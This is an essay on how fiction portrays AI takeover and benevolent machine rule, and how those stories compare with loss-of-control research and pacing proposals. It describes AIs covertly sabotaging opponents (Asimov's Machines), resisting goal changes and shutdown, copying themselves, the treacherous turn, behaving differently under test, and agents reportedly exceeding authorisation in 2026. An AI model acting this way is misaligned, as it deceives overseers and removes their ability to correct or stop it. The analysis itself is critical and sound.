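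The latest proposal, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), appeared in November. It outlines an American law that would require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, and would include "speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement". These limits resemble the rule that Gibson's police enforce. By then Anthropic had begun working with evaluators, a White House accord had recommended similar steps to the rest of the industry, and the American government had moved towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, but the speed limits were still only an outline.

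In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz objects that evaluators are not getting the full access that companies promised, partly because the companies have trade secrets to protect. He also doubts that audits will have any force. Amodei still calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", and Mowshowitz asks whether he would support one that included every relevant country and company. The question is fair, because if everyone joined, Amodei could only object that a pause is undesirable.

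### Inspectors and rivals

The novelists say little about how to check that a ban is working. The Erewhonian magistrate finds a watch by searching a traveller's pockets. An inspector at a data centre has a harder job, because the same computers can run a weather forecast or train a dangerous AI, and they look the same doing either. Gibson gives his police a registry of artificial minds but does not explain how they would notice one getting smarter.

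Verification matters because each side wants to know that the other has stopped. An analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai describes Anthropic's idea of a pause, in which leading laboratories in several countries would stop together and submit to checks. The United States and China would both have to take part. A laboratory that stopped alone would fall behind without making the world much safer.

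The checks would not have to be perfect. Suppose a secret project needed two years to build a superintelligence, and inspectors would usually discover it within six months. Other countries would then have about eighteen months to respond, so a country would gain little by cheating. If the project needed only three months, the same inspectors would probably find it too late. The faster AI can improve itself, the faster inspectors have to work, which is one reason to set up the checks before anyone needs them.

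The Toda Peace Institute's *The limits of a coalition of democracies* recommends drawing on the experience of arms control, which has often had to work between countries that distrust each other. It would give the power to restrict the most dangerous systems to a body with more legitimacy than any group of democracies. That body's inspectors could leak industrial secrets, and an authority strong enough to stop every country from building a superintelligence might misuse its power. In Herbert's empire, people have got rid of the machines but still live under masters.

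All three societies draw a fixed line rather than trying to slow their machines down. The Erewhonians choose a cutoff date, Herbert's rebels forbid computers altogether, and Gibson's police enforce a limit. A fixed line is easier to explain than a rate of progress, and it makes a better story when somebody crosses it. But the line can be badly placed. The Erewhonians gave up a useful mangle because it was too new, and a ban based on age would treat a modern hearing aid the same as a superintelligence.

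Rival states are nearly absent from the novels too. *Dune* has one empire, and the Erewhonians live behind mountains that hardly anyone has crossed. But Butler did see that a society that gives up machines is vulnerable to those that keep them. The Erewhonians have no gunpowder and shoot birds with crossbows. At the end of the book, the narrator escapes to England and looks for investors in a scheme to ship the Erewhonians to Queensland to work on the sugar plantations.

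## What if the warning is wrong?

The Erewhonians gave up every recent machine because of what some machine might one day become. If the professor was mistaken, they went without trains and clocks needlessly. A mistaken ban on superintelligence could deprive people of much more, because a superintelligent machine might cure diseases or prevent wars. Several machines in earlier sections are on humanity's side, including the computers in "The Last Question", Finch's Machine in *Person of Interest* and quite possibly the uploaded Will Caster.

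The machine can also be dangerous in a different way than the scientist was warned. Isaac Asimov and Iain M. Banks wrote about very powerful machines that treat people well. The machines of Jack Williamson and Roger Williams are just as kind and work as designed, but they leave people with nothing to live for.

### Asimov's complaint

Asimov began writing robot stories around 1940, when, as he remembered it, the robots in magazines were always destroying their makers. He named the expectation that artificial beings will turn on their makers the *Frankenstein complex*. In his introduction to *The Rest of the Robots* (1964), he complained that the plot was stale and that its moral, that people should leave some knowledge alone, was a bad one. People put handles on knives and banisters on stairs, and he expected robot engineers to be as sensible. He gave his own robots three built-in laws:

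1. A robot must never hurt people, or let them be hurt "through inaction", meaning by failing to step in.
2. A robot must obey human orders, unless they conflict with the First Law.
3. A robot must protect its own existence, unless this conflicts with the first two laws.

This complaint is fair about stories in which a robot rebels only because somebody dared to make it. It is less convincing about a machine like Colossus, which, unlike a knife with a handle, can look for ways around its safeguards. Asimov knew that safeguards could fail. In "Little Lost Robot" (1947), a colleague accuses the robot psychologist Susan Calvin of having a Frankenstein complex because she wants to destroy sixty-three robots, one of which has a weakened First Law. That robot later attacks her.

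Goode (2018), in *Life, but not as we know it*, instead describes the complex as the fear that unforeseen disasters may happen despite the safeguards. Most good engineers have that fear, and it is much harder to dismiss as a complex.

### The Machines nobody can disobey

Calvin is on the other side of the argument in "The Evitable Conflict", the last story in Asimov's *I, Robot* (1950). COVE's *Isaac Asimov, "The Evitable Conflict"* dates the story to 2052, when superintelligent Machines run the world's economy and there is no war or unemployment. But small things have started to go wrong. A steel company produces too much, a Mexican canal is two months late, and output has fallen at a Spanish mercury mine.

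Stephen Byerley, the World Co-ordinator, discovers that men connected with these failures belong to the Society for Humanity, whose powerful members hate taking instructions from a Machine. He concludes that they are disobeying on purpose to discredit the Machines. He plans to outlaw the Society and make everyone who applies for an executive or technical job swear that they do not belong to it. Calvin tells him that he has it backwards:

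1. The Machines work for everyone, so their First Law forbids them to harm humanity or, through inaction, allow humanity to come to harm.
2. Losing the Machines would do humanity great economic harm, so they must protect themselves for our sake.
3. Whenever an executive disobeys, the Machine learns how far he is likely to stray from its advice. It can then adjust the next piece of advice so that his disobedience produces the result it wanted.
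4. The Machines can therefore arrange small failures that remove their opponents from important jobs, while hurting them as little as possible.

Byerley is horrified, but Calvin approves. One reason to agree with her is that the Machines are gentler than Byerley. They take away a man's factory but leave him able to earn a living elsewhere, while Byerley would purge a whole organisation and admits that this would mean losing some civil liberties.

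Calvin also says that humanity never had any control over its future, because it was always at the mercy of the climate, war and economic forces it did not understand. This argument is weaker, because people can study economic forces and vote for different policies, while the Machines would block any policy that conflicted with their plans. The Machines also deceive people, which the climate does not. Villafranca, the engineer on the canal, insisted that he had followed the Machine faithfully and that it had changed its answer. If he was telling the truth, the Machine ruined his reputation even though he did what it said.

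Calvin admits that her theory is a guess. It would also be very hard to disprove, because she treats every failure as part of the Machines' plan and says they won't explain themselves, since the explanation would make people unhappy. If the Machines were breaking down, Byerley would see much the same thing. Calvin even accepts that they may be secretly leading humanity towards a rigid caste system, if that is best for humanity.

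### Living with the Minds

Banks's novels about the Culture, which began with *Consider Phlebas* (1987), take place in a civilisation of about thirty trillion people. Artificial intelligences called Minds run its starships and the enormous ring-shaped habitats where most people live. In *A Few Notes on the Culture*, Banks (1994) says that humans aboard the ships are "somewhere between passengers, pets and parasites". The Culture's humans live for three or four centuries, lack nothing and work only if they enjoy it. Banks answered "Good grief yes" when an interviewer asked whether he would like to live there.

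Banks gives two reasons why the Minds might put up with us. Their designers, also AIs, make them want to live, understand things and enjoy their existence. And a curious mind would find it boring to fill the galaxy with copies of itself, because there would be nothing left to discover. The second reason isn't very reassuring on its own, since curiosity led Colossus to experiment on people, so most of the Culture's safety must come from the design. Banks concedes that a few AIs still turn out badly, and the Culture offers them redesign, a smaller role or exile.

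The Culture has no laws. Anyone can call a referendum, and every human and machine affected has one vote. A murderer gets a "slap-drone", a machine that follows him for life to stop him from killing again. Sci Phi Journal's *Why the Culture Wins* (2017) praises Banks for seeing that technology would change politics in this way, and asks why a society with such drones would need a criminal justice system. It would probably still need one to avoid assigning drones to innocent people.

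It is also unclear how much the votes matter. Banks says that even the most arrogant ship Minds "at least pretend to listen" when their guests suggest a detour. The encyclopedia article *The Culture* notes that many characters in the novels suspect the Culture's democracy is partly a sham, and that few humans take part in high-level decisions. In *Consider Phlebas*, the hero, Horza, fights for the Culture's enemies because he thinks its people have surrendered their future to machines. He loses, but Banks lets him make his case for most of the book.

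People in the Culture can leave. When the Culture voted to go to war with the Idirans, a minority of its ships and habitats declared themselves neutral, and many of their people preferred to stay outside afterwards. A person who renounces the Culture altogether loses its technology, and its Contact section supervises his arrival wherever he goes. Byerley still has much less freedom than that, because the Machines run the whole Earth.

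### The perfect servants

Jack Williamson published "With Folded Hands" in Astounding Science Fiction in 1947, two years after the first atomic bombs. azurecurve's *The Humanoid Touch* quotes his concern that technology developed "with the best intentions" might be disastrous in the long run.

Underhill, who sells clumsy household androids in a small town, finds that a rival has opened nearby, selling humanoids, graceful black robots controlled by a single brain on a distant planet, Wing IV. Their Prime Directive is "to serve and obey, and guard men from harm". They ask people to sign over their property in exchange for perfect service. Soon they are running the bank and rebuilding Underhill's house, with doors that only they can open. They don't like him to drive or even shave himself. According to the Kirkus review of *The Humanoids*, they forbid anything "dangerous, exciting, or new".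 Underhill thinks of them as angels serving "the ultimate god arisen out of the machine".

His wife's lodger, a sick old man named Sledge, confesses that he made them. In the text reprinted in Sam Moskowitz's anthology *Doorway Into Time*, he explains that his research in physics had led to a war that destroyed almost all life on Wing IV. He stopped trusting people and decided to build machines that nobody could use as weapons. Politicians and adventurers wanted unrestricted ones to loot other planets, so he designed the controlling brain to protect itself from all human interference. He understood his mistake only when a man came to kill him, and by then he could not interfere with the brain either. Forbin's colleagues did the same when they sealed Colossus against saboteurs, since protection that keeps out everyone who might misuse a machine also keeps out an inventor who has changed his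 mind.

Sledge spends about fifty years running from the humanoids. With Underhill's help, he builds a device to disable them from 109 light years away. According to Writing Atlas' *With Folded Hands*, the device doesn't work, and the humanoids take Sledge to hospital. Underhill finds him healthy and cheerful. The humanoids say that a brain tumour had made him imagine he was their creator. Underhill hurriedly assures them that he is perfectly happy, so that they won't operate on him too, and rides home with his hands folded because there is nothing left for them to do.

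The humanoids claim to have eliminated unhappiness on many planets, and most of their subjects would probably say they are happy. But Underhill says so out of fear, and Sledge says so because the humanoids have altered his brain. Neither answer shows that the humanoids are good for people. Any ruler that can change what its subjects feel can improve their reported happiness without improving their lives.

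Stoddard wrote *Robots, liberty and the tyranny of "benevolence"* as an appreciation for a libertarian society that honoured the story in 2018, and observes in it that science fiction writers often comment on one another's work. The Prime Directive does sound like a short version of Asimov's laws. It also shows how much depends on the words "through inaction", since a robot that only had to avoid injuring people would have let Underhill shave.

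### Lawrence and Caroline

In Roger Williams's novel *The Metamorphosis of Prime Intellect*, published online in 2002, a computer scientist named Lawrence builds a superintelligence designed to follow Asimov's laws. He refuses to give the army a version that could kill. While trying to save Lawrence's job, the machine makes a discovery in physics that lets it move and reshape matter at will.

In Williams's *The Metamorphosis of Prime Intellect*, Lawrence then tries to add three restrictions. The machine accepts rules against altering people without their permission and against reading their minds. It rejects a rule against changing their surroundings without permission, because the First Law forbids it to let the patients in a nearby hospital die. Lawrence could still trip the circuit breakers in the basement, which would probably stop the machine, but he can't bring himself to do it. He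 loves the machine, and he realises that he built it "to prove himself the equal of God".

Prime Intellect abolishes death and moves humanity into a simulated world where people can have whatever they ask for. It also shuts down life on four hundred other planets, because aliens might one day threaten people and fell outside Lawrence's definition of "human". Lawrence spends nearly six centuries watching its reasoning on a screen, unable to change anything.

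Caroline, an old woman whom the machine rescued from death on its first night, detests a life in which nothing is at stake. She rows and sails for 186 days to reach Lawrence's island and blame him, and finds that he is as powerless as she is. He shows her the ratio that the machine calculates for any action, the harm of acting divided by the harm of not acting. The machine must act if the ratio falls below one, but for undoing the move to the simulated world it is 4.6.

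Caroline tells the machine that people need something to work for and that those who have everything given to them are no longer human, and the number falls to 3.8. She says some people have had the machine stimulate the pleasure centres of their brains and will never do anything else. Given unlimited time, she argues, everyone will end up like that, so the machine will have destroyed more people than it saved. The number settles at 1.12. Lawrence says he agrees with her, which brings it to 1.002, and then asks for the same stimulation. At 0.999 the machine has to undo what it did, but it no longer has the resources, and it crashes.

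Caroline's prediction depends on how the temptation changes over time. If each person had a one-in-a-thousand chance per century of giving in, about 63 per cent would have done so after a thousand centuries, and almost everybody after ten thousand. But if the chance halved every century as people learned to resist, only about one person in five hundred would ever give in.

She also has no right to decide for everyone. Lawrence has told her that most people are glad to be rid of pain and death, yet the two of them destroy the world these people live in without asking them. The destruction may not have worked, either. In *So what happend to the Transmigration?*, Williams describes an unfinished sequel in which everyone wakes up in the simulated world again and new characters succeed where Caroline and Lawrence "failed".

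### A ruler nobody can remove

Byerley can't dismiss the Machines, Underhill can't send the humanoids away, and Lawrence misses his only chance to turn off Prime Intellect. The people of the Culture can leave, but they seem to have no collective way to overrule the Minds. Is a benevolent ruler acceptable if the people it rules can't remove or overrule it?

The case for yes is that such a ruler could prevent enormous suffering. Asimov's Machines have ended war, and Prime Intellect saves patients who would have died that night. Someone who dies in a preventable war loses self-government along with everything else, so it is hard to argue that he was better off without the Machines.

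John Stuart Mill considered a human version of this question in *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861). He rejected the common claim that absolute monarchy would be the best form of government if the monarch were sure to be good. Even if the monarch saw everything, he argued, subjects who never decide anything important would lose the ability to do it and eventually stop caring. In Asimov's story, Europe's deputy leader, Madame Szegeczowska, has stopped caring. She compares her region to Greece under Roman rule: "a sort of death, but it was restful".

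Other philosophers, including Philip Pettit, object to the dependence itself. A slave whose master never interferes with him is still not free, because the master could start tomorrow. The Culture's humans are in a similar position, even if the ships listen to them politely.

People also have a practical reason to keep the power to remove a ruler that seems good. They lose little by keeping it, since they need never use it if the ruler is good, and it could save them if they have misjudged the ruler or the ruler changes. But the power is also dangerous. Sledge's warlords would have welcomed an off switch, and a mob could cause a famine by turning off the machine that distributes food. A slow procedure that needed wide agreement, like amending a constitution, would reduce these risks. But it wouldn't work against a machine that could manipulate the vote, as Asimov's Machines certainly could.

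Caroline's complaint about purpose is separate, because people could govern themselves and still have nothing worthwhile to do. Banks wrote that people hate to feel exploited, "but they also hate to feel useless", and he thought the Culture's citizens would find pleasure alone slightly empty. They feel useful partly through Contact, which helps other civilisations, although he admitted that most of them do so vicariously.

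Still, people enjoy chess although computers play it better, and they run marathons they could drive. Underhill's situation is worse because the humanoids won't let him do things for himself. A wiser ruler could let people climb mountains and make their own mistakes, as the Minds do. That freedom answers much of Caroline's objection, but people still couldn't remove the ruler.

Someone already living happily under the Minds would have little reason to rebel, but whoever decides whether to create them has to judge their benevolence before they have ruled anyone, and may not be able to reverse the decision.

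### Is the fear Western?

Goode thinks AI seems creepy because it falls between "Western (and humanist)" ideas of life and non-life. Geraci also called the mixture of dread and attraction peculiarly Western. A popular version of this idea attributes the difference between the Terminator and Japan's Astro Boy to Shinto or Buddhism. Astro Boy is a robot child who has protected people in Osamu Tezuka's comics since 1952.

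The stories don't divide neatly into friendly Japanese robots and hostile Western ones. Astro Boy's maker builds him to replace a dead son, then abandons him much as Frankenstein abandons his creature, selling him to a circus when he fails to grow. The children's series *Doraemon* is about a lovable robot cat, but in one of its films robots rebel and put the humans in jail. Western stories include the sympathetic machines of Banks, Asimov and *WALL-E* as well as James Cameron's hostile ones.

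Surveys don't clearly support the contrast either. Christoph Bartneck and colleagues (2007) questioned 467 people in seven countries and found that the Americans had the most positive attitude to robots and the Mexicans the most negative. The Japanese were less positive than the stereotype suggests. About half of the participants came from online communities devoted to Aibo, Sony's robot dog, so they weren't typical of their countries, but the result still casts doubt on the idea that Shinto is enough to make people welcome robots.

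Comparing Japan with "the West" also leaves out most of the world. *Imagining AI* (2023), a collection edited by Stephen Cave and Kanta Dihal, includes chapters on Soviet and Chinese science fiction and on the stories of the Indian film-maker Satyajit Ray. Another chapter, by Hirofumi Katsuno and Daniel White, examines both Japanese engineers who build emotional robots and the political uses of the claim that Japan is different.

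Most of this evidence is about human-scale robots. A family that would love to have Doraemon in the house might still object to a machine that ran the economy and that nobody could remove from power.

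## How closely do the stories match the danger researchers describe?

Many AI researchers also worry about a machine that nobody can remove from power, a problem they call loss of control. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) reviewed the evidence on it in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, with guidance from more than 100 experts, including nominees from over 30 countries. Their definition, which appears in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026), covers situations in which AI systems "operate outside of anyone's control" and people could regain control only at extreme cost, or not at all.

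Humans could lose control of AI systems that learned to evade oversight, carry out long-term plans and resist attempts to shut them down, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*. Computer Weekly reports that in February 2026 Bengio and colleagues did not think any system could do this yet, and had too little evidence to tell when or how one might. Some experts call loss of control implausible and others think it likely enough to matter, according to ASIS International, an association of security professionals.

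The gloomiest well-known account is *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. They argue that engineers grow a modern AI system rather than design it. Training adjusts billions of numbers until the system performs well, but nobody chooses the goals it ends up with. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligence made this way to pursue something nobody wanted, and to kill everyone in the process.

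### Hatred and indifference

AM, the computer in Harlan Ellison's story, tortures people because it hates them. *The Singularity Controversy* (Eden 2016), a report for policymakers, says that nearly all careful writers on superintelligence reject this kind of villain. They are more afraid of a machine that is indifferent to people. Eden gives the example of the sea mink, which hunters drove to extinction without meaning to. He also quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom's example of a superintelligence whose main goal is to make paperclips. It turns the whole Earth into paperclip factories because its well-meaning programmers forgot to make it care about anything else.

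An indifferent machine could still behave much like an enemy. A machine built to make paperclips could resist being switched off without fearing death, because it can't make paperclips once it is off. Eden uses Skynet as his example of a malevolent machine, but in *Terminator 2* Skynet starts the war when its makers try to turn it off, which is fairly close to what researchers fear. The humanoid robots that hunt the survivors have more to do with the needs of an action film.

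Prime Intellect, in Roger Williams's novel, may be the best fictional example of indifference. It looks after everyone who fits its maker's definition of a human being and wipes out the aliens who don't. Eden describes a well-meaning superintelligence that doesn't understand what people value and decides to keep us all on hallucinogenic drugs. Jack Williamson's humanoids do something similar when they operate on Sledge's brain to make him cheerful.

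Indifference can be deadly, as it was for the sea mink, but people are also indifferent to most beetles and leave them alone. An indifferent machine, like Lem's Golem XIV, would endanger people if it wanted land or electricity that they need.

### Waking up and getting better

Skynet becomes self-aware on a particular day, and Fredric Brown's machine becomes a god when somebody closes a circuit. Real AI systems have improved gradually and unevenly. By early 2026, Bengio and colleagues report, AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that would take a person about half an hour, up from less than ten minutes a year earlier. Leading systems could solve International Mathematical Olympiad problems at a gold-medal standard but still had trouble counting the objects in a picture. These systems improved without anyone settling whether they were conscious, and a machine that isn't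 aware of anything could still carry out a harmful plan.

Bengio and colleagues think AI progress could level off before 2030, but could also accelerate dramatically if AI systems begin to speed up AI research, as in Good's intelligence explosion.

The danger may also be hard to see. Models have become more likely to tell a test from real use and to behave differently during the test, so testers could miss a dangerous ability. *Ex Machina* is close to the truth, because Ava charms the man testing her while she plans her escape. However, a model can recognise a test without planning anything, so this finding alone doesn't show that real systems are like Ava.

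### One inventor, one machine, one switch

In *Ex Machina*, Nathan Bateman builds Ava in a remote house with no colleagues. *Colossus* and *Artificial* are more realistic in this respect because their creators have rivals, as real AI companies do. Bengio and colleagues counted twelve companies that published or updated documents in 2025 explaining how they would manage the risks of more capable models. In most films somebody else has to tell the creator about the danger, but these companies describe it themselves and go on building. The closest fictional parallel is Forbin in D. F. Jones's novel, who fears his own computer and still hands it over.

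Film-makers usually put the machine in one body or one room so that the hero has something to attack. But software can run in many places at once, as *Terminator 3* accurately shows with a Skynet that has no central computer. The Future of Life Institute's *Superintelligence Imagined* (2024) defines superintelligence broadly enough to include many weaker systems working together. Each copy still needs hardware, and the most capable systems need a great deal of it, so an escaped system could hide in fewer places than *Terminator 3* suggests.

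The astronaut in *2001* can reach HAL's hardware and loses little by disconnecting it. At least 700 million people were using leading AI systems every week by early 2026, and in some countries more than half the population used AI. If one of these systems became dangerous, many people would object to losing it because they rely on it for their work.

*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* distinguishes between control that is extremely costly to regain and control that is impossible to regain. *Transcendence* illustrates the first, since the characters can stop Will Caster only by cutting off electric power around the world. In Williamson's story, people cannot regain control, but they are still alive, which fits the paper's observation that a permanent loss of control would not always mean extinction.

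In 2026 AI laboratories reported that some of their agents had gone beyond what they were authorised to do and had broken into other organisations' computers during tests. As in the films, the makers had not asked for this and their safeguards failed. But the agents seem to have been pursuing the tasks they were given rather than trying to rule anyone, and people were able to stop them.

### Why films are poor evidence

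In *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence*, published in October 2007, Yudkowsky wrote that when he tried to explain advanced AI, more than half of his listeners began by asking whether he meant something like *The Terminator* or *The Matrix*. He knew that people don't take these films for prophecy, since nobody hid in a fallout shelter on 29 August 1997, the date of Skynet's war in the *Terminator* films. But he noticed that people talk about the war as if it had happened on some other planet and might happen again here.

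Yudkowsky's main objection is that an author can't be uncertain. A forecaster can give several outcomes a probability each, but an author has to choose one version of every detail. Yudkowsky shows how silly the forecaster's approach would look in a story by giving his hero a weapon that is a titanium sword with 30 per cent probability and an iron crowbar with 20 per cent.

Each detail a writer adds makes the whole story less likely to come true. Suppose a plot has ten important details, and each has an even chance of being right if the earlier ones are. The chance that all ten are right is one in 1,024. Someone who asks whether the future will be like *The Matrix* has picked one very detailed possibility from an enormous number, usually without evidence for it.

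Films also influence which questions people ask. *The Matrix* makes people wonder who would win a war between humans and machines. Yudkowsky would rather they ask how many kinds of artificial mind are possible, and how much the future depends on how people build the first ones. He admits that fiction has misled him too. He once indignantly defended the abilities of a character in a Vernor Vinge novel, arguing that the man had lost most of his hardware, before remembering that the character was fictional.

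*Generalization From Fictional Evidence* (Nesov, Ravid and steven0461) defines the fallacy as drawing conclusions about the real world from statements "invented and selected for the purpose of writing fiction". Because of that selection, counting fictional disasters doesn't show how likely real ones are. Suppose writers offer a studio 100 stories about AI, and the machine does something terrible in ten of them. The studio buys those ten, because a machine that works properly gives the characters no problem to solve. If there had been ninety such stories, the studio could still have bought ten. The audience sees ten disasters either way, and can't tell from them which kind of story the writers thought more likely, let alone which is more likely to happen.

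If the same films would exist whether AI was safe or dangerous, a warning's resemblance to them is not evidence against it. Studios also favour happy endings. Yudkowsky quotes Bostrom, who asked when anyone had last seen a film in which humanity went extinct without warning and with nothing to replace it. Bostrom thought this might be much more likely than a human victory over an army of robots, but not much fun to watch. People who learn about the subject from films may therefore overestimate their chances of surviving a catastrophe.

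### Plots and hypotheses

Eden complains that critics often attack the plot of a film and think they have refuted a scientific hypothesis. Some even attribute the plot to researchers who have rejected it. In *The Matrix*, for example, machines farm human beings for electricity. This is easy to refute, because feeding people would take more energy than the machines could get from them. But that objection doesn't apply to Bostrom's paperclip factory, which doesn't need any people.

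Someone who hypothesizes that a superintelligence would resist being switched off has to give reasons, and critics can then look for a weak step in the argument. A screenwriter only has to keep the audience from noticing a weak step during the film.

Some hypotheses about superintelligence are still hard to test. Eden thinks all careful accounts of the singularity claim that machines or enhanced humans will become superintelligent, that change is accelerating, and that history will break at a point beyond which nobody can foresee events. A critic can check whether computers are getting faster, but it is much harder to check a claim about what happens after that break. A screenwriter's guess about that period may be no worse than a philosopher's unless the philosopher has a good argument.

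### *Writing Doom*

Suzy Shepherd's short film *Writing Doom* (2024) is about the difficulty of turning the researchers' version into a story. The writers of a television drama about British intelligence learn that the executives want a superintelligence as the villain of the sixth season. One writer objects that it would be too easy to defeat, but Max, a newcomer studying for a doctorate in machine learning, says it would be impossible.

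The writers want to know why the machine would be a villain at all. Max asks them to imagine a chess program that tries to maximize its chance of winning. If it were intelligent enough, it could take over the world's computers and electricity to study more chess, without hating anyone, and millions of people would starve when the food supply failed.

Somebody suggests watching the machine and turning it off if it does anything suspicious. Max replies with a story about a five-year-old who inherits a company worth billions and has to hire an adult to run it. A dishonest candidate will behave well while the child is watching. The child may even prefer him, because an honest adult would forbid ice cream for dinner every night. Researchers use the term "treacherous turn" for the moment when a machine that has behaved well in this way stops pretending.

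The writers then divide into two teams and play out the plot. The human team tries three moves:

1. They ask the machine to let them change its goals. It refuses, because with different goals it would no longer achieve the ones it has now.
2. They try to switch it off, but it has already copied itself onto other computers.
3. They propose turning off all the electricity on Earth. Nobody can explain how to persuade the whole world to do this at once, and the machine would have stayed hidden until it could protect its power supply.

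One writer complains that the other side can't keep winning by saying that it is smarter. Max answers that he can't say how Stockfish, a chess program, will beat him, only that it will. The complaint is stronger than this answer suggests, because Stockfish starts each game with as many pieces as its opponent. Without its queen and rooks, it would probably lose to a decent club player. A new superintelligence would own nothing at first, so its chances would depend partly on how much people had already put under its control.

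The head writer finally phones the producers, who tell the team to drop the "super" and write a normal AI story. This is a small example of the selection effect. The writers have just agreed on the most realistic version they can think of, but viewers won't see it because the heroes have no chance. Max suggests a prevention plot set in the present instead.

Shepherd's own film was also selected, winning the $20,000 grand prize in a Future of Life Institute contest with more than 180 entries. The institute had asked entrants to explain how superintelligence might threaten humanity, so an equally good film arguing that it wouldn't had little chance of a prize. In a podcast interview with the institute, Shepherd said she could have made another film about how unimportant the risk was, and that knowing this made her slightly uneasy about the one she made.

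### Stories as thought experiments

Some readers thought Yudkowsky and his allies were too hard on fiction. In the 2008 blog post *From Future Shock to Future Fatigue*, Jim Fehlinger complains that some futurists have started to "pooh-pooh all science fiction" as an irrational way to reason about the future.

A good reply to Yudkowsky is that some stories work as thought experiments. Physicists and philosophers often use invented cases to find out what an idea implies, without asking how often those cases occur. Einstein did this when he imagined chasing a beam of light.

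Williamson's "With Folded Hands" can test the idea that a machine will be safe if it is ordered to serve people and guard them from harm. One coherent example of such a machine making life miserable shows that those orders don't guarantee safety. It doesn't matter that Williamson chose an unhappy ending, so long as it follows from the orders. Brown's "Answer" doesn't meet this condition, because its thunderbolt doesn't follow from anything. Eden agrees that some science fiction has greatly improved our understanding of how AI might behave, but thinks most blockbusters have added to the confusion.

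Shepherd had read Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* in 2018 and thought she understood the subject. Then, while she was writing her script, one of her characters suggested turning the machine off, and she realised she didn't know what was wrong with the idea. After that, whenever she didn't understand something, she gave her doubt to a character and read until she could write the reply.

But her own reasoning was not enough. A researcher in AI safety corrected her first draft and approved of it. About a week before filming, a second reader told her she had left out the main point, the treacherous turn, so she added the story of the child and the company. He also questioned some passages the first reader had liked, and even specialists may disagree about the assumptions a thought experiment depends on.

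Yudkowsky uses fiction this way too. Part of his book with Soares tells the story of Sable, an imaginary AI that escapes from its makers and destroys humanity. Yudkowsky and Soares don't claim to know that events would happen in this order. Like Max, they think the ending is easier to predict than the steps that lead to it. This is consistent with Yudkowsky's essay as long as the argument in the other chapters supports the conclusion. A reader who remembers what Sable did but forgets the argument is using fiction as evidence.

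### Artificial stupidity

The literary scholar Michael Falk thinks the whole debate pays too much attention to superintelligence. In *Artificial Stupidity* (2020), he accepts that such a machine is possible but argues that a fearful fascination with it, which he calls Frankenstein Syndrome, distracts people from the harm that unintelligent systems already do.

Falk borrows a distinction from the philosopher Immanuel Kant. Some people make mistakes because they lack a concept, which they can learn. Others have the right concepts but apply them in the wrong situations, and knowing more gives them more ways to go wrong. Falk's example of the second kind of stupidity is GoogLeNet, a program that won an image-recognition contest in 2014. It sorted pictures into 1,000 categories, and the correct label was among its five best guesses about 93 per cent of the time. It could not recognise when a picture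 belonged to none of the categories. Rotating an object or changing a few pixels could make a program of this type confidently give an absurd answer. Falk worries that similar programs identify people in airports and judge whether defendants are likely to skip bail.

He finds better guides to this danger in older literature. In Edmund Spenser's *The Faerie Queene*, a knight who represents justice has a servant called Talus, an iron man who punishes lawbreakers. Talus obeys completely and shows no mercy. The knight gradually leaves more of the work to him, including cruelties the knight would not commit himself. When they capture a woman named Munera, the knight pities her but lets Talus chop off her hands and feet. Stories about machines that rebel leave out this kind of harm, which Talus does with his master's permission.

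Falk is right that machines don't have to be superintelligent to hurt people, but it is harder to show that fear of superintelligent machines crowds out fear of simpler ones. He cites bestselling books and the box office success of Marvel's superhero films, which show what people like to read and watch rather than what governments neglect. The *International AI Safety Report* offers somewhat better evidence for his view. The 2025 edition covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage, but the 2026 edition dropped these topics to concentrate on the most capable systems. Bengio and colleagues say they wanted to complement other bodies that study such problems, and the 2026 edition still discusses unreliable systems and AI's effects on jobs.

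Falk's technical example, a 2014 program limited to 1,000 categories, is also dated. It is weak evidence about the limits of systems that can write software and solve Olympiad problems. But those systems also make strange mistakes, so his point about confident stupidity still applies.

The best answer to Falk is that the two dangers have a lot in common. Talus and the paperclip machine both carry out a narrow task without checking whether the result makes sense, though the paperclip machine has far more power. Some precautions would help with both, such as independent testing and a person with the authority to overrule the machine. But research money and officials' time are limited, and a defendant jailed because of a bad prediction could reasonably object if the government spent all of both on a machine that nobody has built yet.

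## Have the stories influenced AI's makers, governments and AI systems?

In complaining that superintelligence distracts people from other dangers, Falk assumes that stories can change what people do. This is hard to test, because nobody can rerun Alan Turing's life without *Erewhon* or Ronald Reagan's presidency without *WarGames*. The evidence about people therefore comes mostly from what they said and what others remember. AI systems are easier to study, because researchers can train similar systems on different text and compare the results.

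### Turing, Good and HAL

At least one founder of computer science had Butler's novel *Erewhon* in mind. In *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, Turing (1951) argued on a BBC radio discussion programme that thinking machines would soon outstrip our "feeble powers", because they would not die and could sharpen their wits by talking to one another. He therefore expected them to take control at some stage, as Butler had described. His best-known paper on machine intelligence, published the year before, lists *Erewhon* in its bibliography.

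Turing's two reasons are separate from the Erewhonian professor's argument, and their strength doesn't depend on Butler's book. Turing took an example, and perhaps the idea, from *Erewhon*, but he didn't offer it as proof. He may not have been entirely serious about the subject. His friend Robin Gandy remembered him reading parts of the 1950 paper aloud with a smile, and sometimes a giggle.

Good's remark that science fiction is sometimes worth taking seriously is also weaker evidence of the stories' influence than it looks. His argument for an intelligence explosion doesn't depend on any story, and he could have first heard such ideas from Turing, his fellow codebreaker at Bletchley Park during the war.

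Scientists soon influenced the stories in return. While making *2001*, Kubrick consulted both Good and Marvin Minsky, who co-founded the AI laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Kubrick later said that most advanced computer theorists believed a sufficiently intelligent machine would inevitably develop emotions such as fear, love and envy. In *Orga is not Mecha*, the literary scholar Heffernan (2023) describes the influence as circular, because HAL then became a goal for AI researchers, who were still asking fifty years later whether they could build a computer to match him. A researcher who treats HAL as independent evidence of what computers will be like may only be relying on guesses from the 1960s.

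Film-makers and engineers have also influenced each other in friendlier ways. Heffernan mentions that the MIT roboticist Cynthia Breazeal took inspiration from *Star Wars* for her emotional robots and later advised Kubrick on *A.I. Artificial Intelligence*. But IBM withdrew its support from *2001* when it learned what HAL does to the crew.

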